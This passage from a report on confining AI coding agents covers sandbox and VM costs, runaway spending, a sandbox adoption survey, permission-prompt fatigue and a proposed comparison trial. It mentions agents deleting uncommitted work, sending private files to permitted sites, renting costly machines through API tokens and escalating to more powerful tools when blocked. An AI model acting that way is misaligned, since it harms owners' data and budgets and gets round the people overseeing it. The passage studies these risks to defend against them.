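For such jobs, a person can set aside a fixed number of machines in advance. Suppose alice rents four machines for a weekend, each with one Nvidia H100 GPU. DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing* lists them at $4.41 an hour, so 48 hours cost 4 × 48 × $4.41 = $847. She gives the agent an SSH key that works only on those four. The agent can start, stop and rearrange its jobs without asking, but it can't rent a fifth machine.

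However, alice pays for idle time. If the agent keeps the GPUs busy for only half the weekend, each useful hour costs $8.82. DigitalOcean charges for the machines until the customer destroys them, even if they are switched off. Alice should schedule their deletion from somewhere the agent can't reach, and copy the results off before it runs.

### A month's bill for four agents

Suppose a small company has four coding agents, each working 160 hours a month with two virtual processors and 4 GiB of memory. DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing for virtual machines* lists a VM of that size at $24 a month. At the rates in E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, a microVM of the same size costs 2 × $0.0504 + 4 × $0.0162 = $0.1656 an hour.

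We assume that an administrator costs $60 an hour and spends 30 minutes a month maintaining each machine or shared image, plus 10 minutes for each agent account on a shared machine.

| Arrangement | Computing | Administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small VMs, on all month | 4 × $24 = $96 | 120 minutes = $120 | $216 |
| MicroVMs, billed by the second | 4 × 160 × $0.1656 = $106 | 30 minutes = $30 | $136 |
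| Four users on one VM with 4 processors and 8 GiB | $48 | 70 minutes = $70 | $118 |

The shared VM is cheapest partly because it has half as much total memory. This is reasonable if the agents rarely run heavy tests at the same time. If they often do, the company needs the $96 machine, and the total rises to $166.

Administration costs more than computing for both kinds of rented VM, so the ranking depends on the assumed hours. A script that cut the work on each small VM to 10 minutes would bring the first row down to $136, the same as the microVMs. Even $70 a month for administration, or $840 a year, is worth paying if it prevents one $8,400 loss every ten years. A company whose customers depend on its database could lose that much in a day.

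A microVM at these rates is cheaper than a $24 VM for up to 145 hours a month. Running one nonstop for 30 days would cost $119. Much of that would pay for idle time, because E2B charges for a sandbox's processors and memory whether or not the agent is using them. In a study of 144 coding tasks, *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that running commands and other tools took 13–24% of the total time. E2B doesn't charge for a sandbox while it is paused, but something has to trigger the pause.

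Plans and prices can change the result. E2B's basic plan has no monthly fee, but the next plan costs $150 a month, more than the whole microVM bill in the table. Under DigitalOcean's newer pricing, which has no monthly cap, a machine with the same size and disk would cost about $42 for 30 days. Hetzner, a cheaper German provider, raised the price of one small VM from €3.99 to €5.49 a month in June, according to webhosting.today (2026).

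### What an agent can spend

A fixed machine limits what an agent can spend on computing. The price of the $24 VM stays the same whatever the agent does, except that DigitalOcean charges $0.01 per GiB for outgoing data above the monthly allowance. Sending an extra 1,000 GiB would add $10.

With a token that can create machines, the same agent could rent one with eight H100 GPUs for $35.28 an hour, more than the small VM costs in a month. Ten such machines running for a weekend would cost almost $17,000. An agent with API access can spend at most roughly the account's quota times the hourly price times the hours until someone notices, and alerts reduce only the number of hours.

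Usage-based billing can lead to unexpectedly large bills even without API access. In the forum thread *My sprites bill ended up much larger than I expected*, a customer of the hosting company Fly.io describes agents that often got stuck. The customer had assumed that idle sandboxes would cost little, but the bill included over $200 for memory and only $15 for processor time. Fly.io later refunded the bill. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that waiting agents need little processor time.

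### Why many people run no sandbox

Prasakis surveyed potential users before building SideKernel. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and only 26 of those (38%) ran them in a sandbox. Another 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried. The respondents could choose several reasons:

| Group | Reason or difficulty | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never used a sandbox (35) | Had never considered it | 21 |
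| | Didn't know of a good option | 11 |
| | Benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| | Thought the agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Stopped using one (7) | Benefit not worth the effort | 6 |
| Current and former users (33) | Had to set everything up again | 8 |
| | Trouble with ports or networking | 8 |
| | Sharing files was hard or slow | 7 |
| | The sandbox was slow, or slowed the computer | 4 |

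The survey is weak evidence. Prasakis recruited people through a personal professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Prasakis thinks real use is probably well below 38%, which seems right because a third of the agents' users in the survey worked in security.

The answers still suggest that setup and file sharing put people off more than speed does. Six of the seven people who gave up thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, though seven is a tiny number. To reduce that effort, SideKernel automatically opens the current folder in the sandbox, copies in the user's Claude Code settings and makes the sandbox's network ports available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts that some of this convenience adds risk, since the agent can destroy anything in the open folder.

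Prasakis compared what SideKernel and competing systems can do, but didn't measure how much any of them slows an agent down. Measurements of other systems suggest that the delay is usually small once the agent is running. Maiti found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer, which hardly affected those agents.

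In *AgentCgroup*'s tests, where tasks lasted 5 to 11 minutes on average, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Part of that is the agent's own start-up, which would happen without a container too. Keeping one container for a whole day's work avoids most of the delay.

### Do fewer prompts make people safer?

Confinement can also save time, because an agent with firm limits doesn't need to ask permission for every command. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. It didn't say how many people or sessions this covered, or whether harmful actions became more or less common.

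Fewer prompts may help because people approve by habit. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. An 84% cut would reduce 100 prompts in a session to 16, so the user might keep refusing at the early rate. Even then, the user would approve about five in six dangerous commands, so most of the safety gain has to come from the sandbox's limits rather than from a more attentive user.

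Prompts also annoy people into switching them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that in practice allowed almost any command. A sandbox gives these people some protection without bringing the prompts back. Users seem to read larger requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single commands. This is encouraging for the Terraform process above, in which a person makes one decision about a whole change.

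However, fewer prompts could lower safety if the sandbox is too loose. A prompt may be the last chance to stop an agent from deleting uncommitted work in the project folder or sending a private file to a permitted website. People may also leave an agent alone for longer because they believe the sandbox will contain it. In March 2026 Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host weakens the isolation. An owner who avoids this maintenance by sharing the home directory and allowing every website loses the sandbox's protection as well as the prompts.

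The best evidence about harm concerns Anthropic's automatic check, which also replaces prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, removing prompts doesn't seem to increase harm when something else checks the commands.

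### Running the same jobs under every arrangement

The best way to measure the effects of confinement would be to give agents the same jobs under each arrangement and record how many they finish, how long they take and what they damage. The jobs should cover every row of the first table, because confinement would barely hinder code editing but would severely hinder deployments.

Tu and Tu offer a good way to score the results. They count a test run as a "safe success" only if the agent finishes the task, leaves the system in exactly the right state and attempts nothing forbidden. By this measure, a small model succeeded in 64% of runs before they trained it to respect limits, and 98% afterwards. A trial of hosting should also record what agents do when a limit blocks them, since Yang and colleagues found that errors lead many agents to use more powerful tools.

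Differences in success rates would be fairly cheap to measure. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680 runs for each arrangement, or 3,400 for all five. At 8 minutes a run and E2B's rates, the computing would cost about $75 before model charges. If each run also needed two minutes of someone's attention for prompts, approvals or repairs, that would add 113 hours, or $6,800 at the rate assumed above. The trial would still have to include people, because their time is a large part of the cost of confinement.

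Serious harm would seldom occur in 3,400 ordinary runs, so testers would need to plant hazards in some of the jobs, like the forgotten token in the test suggested for the PocketOS case.
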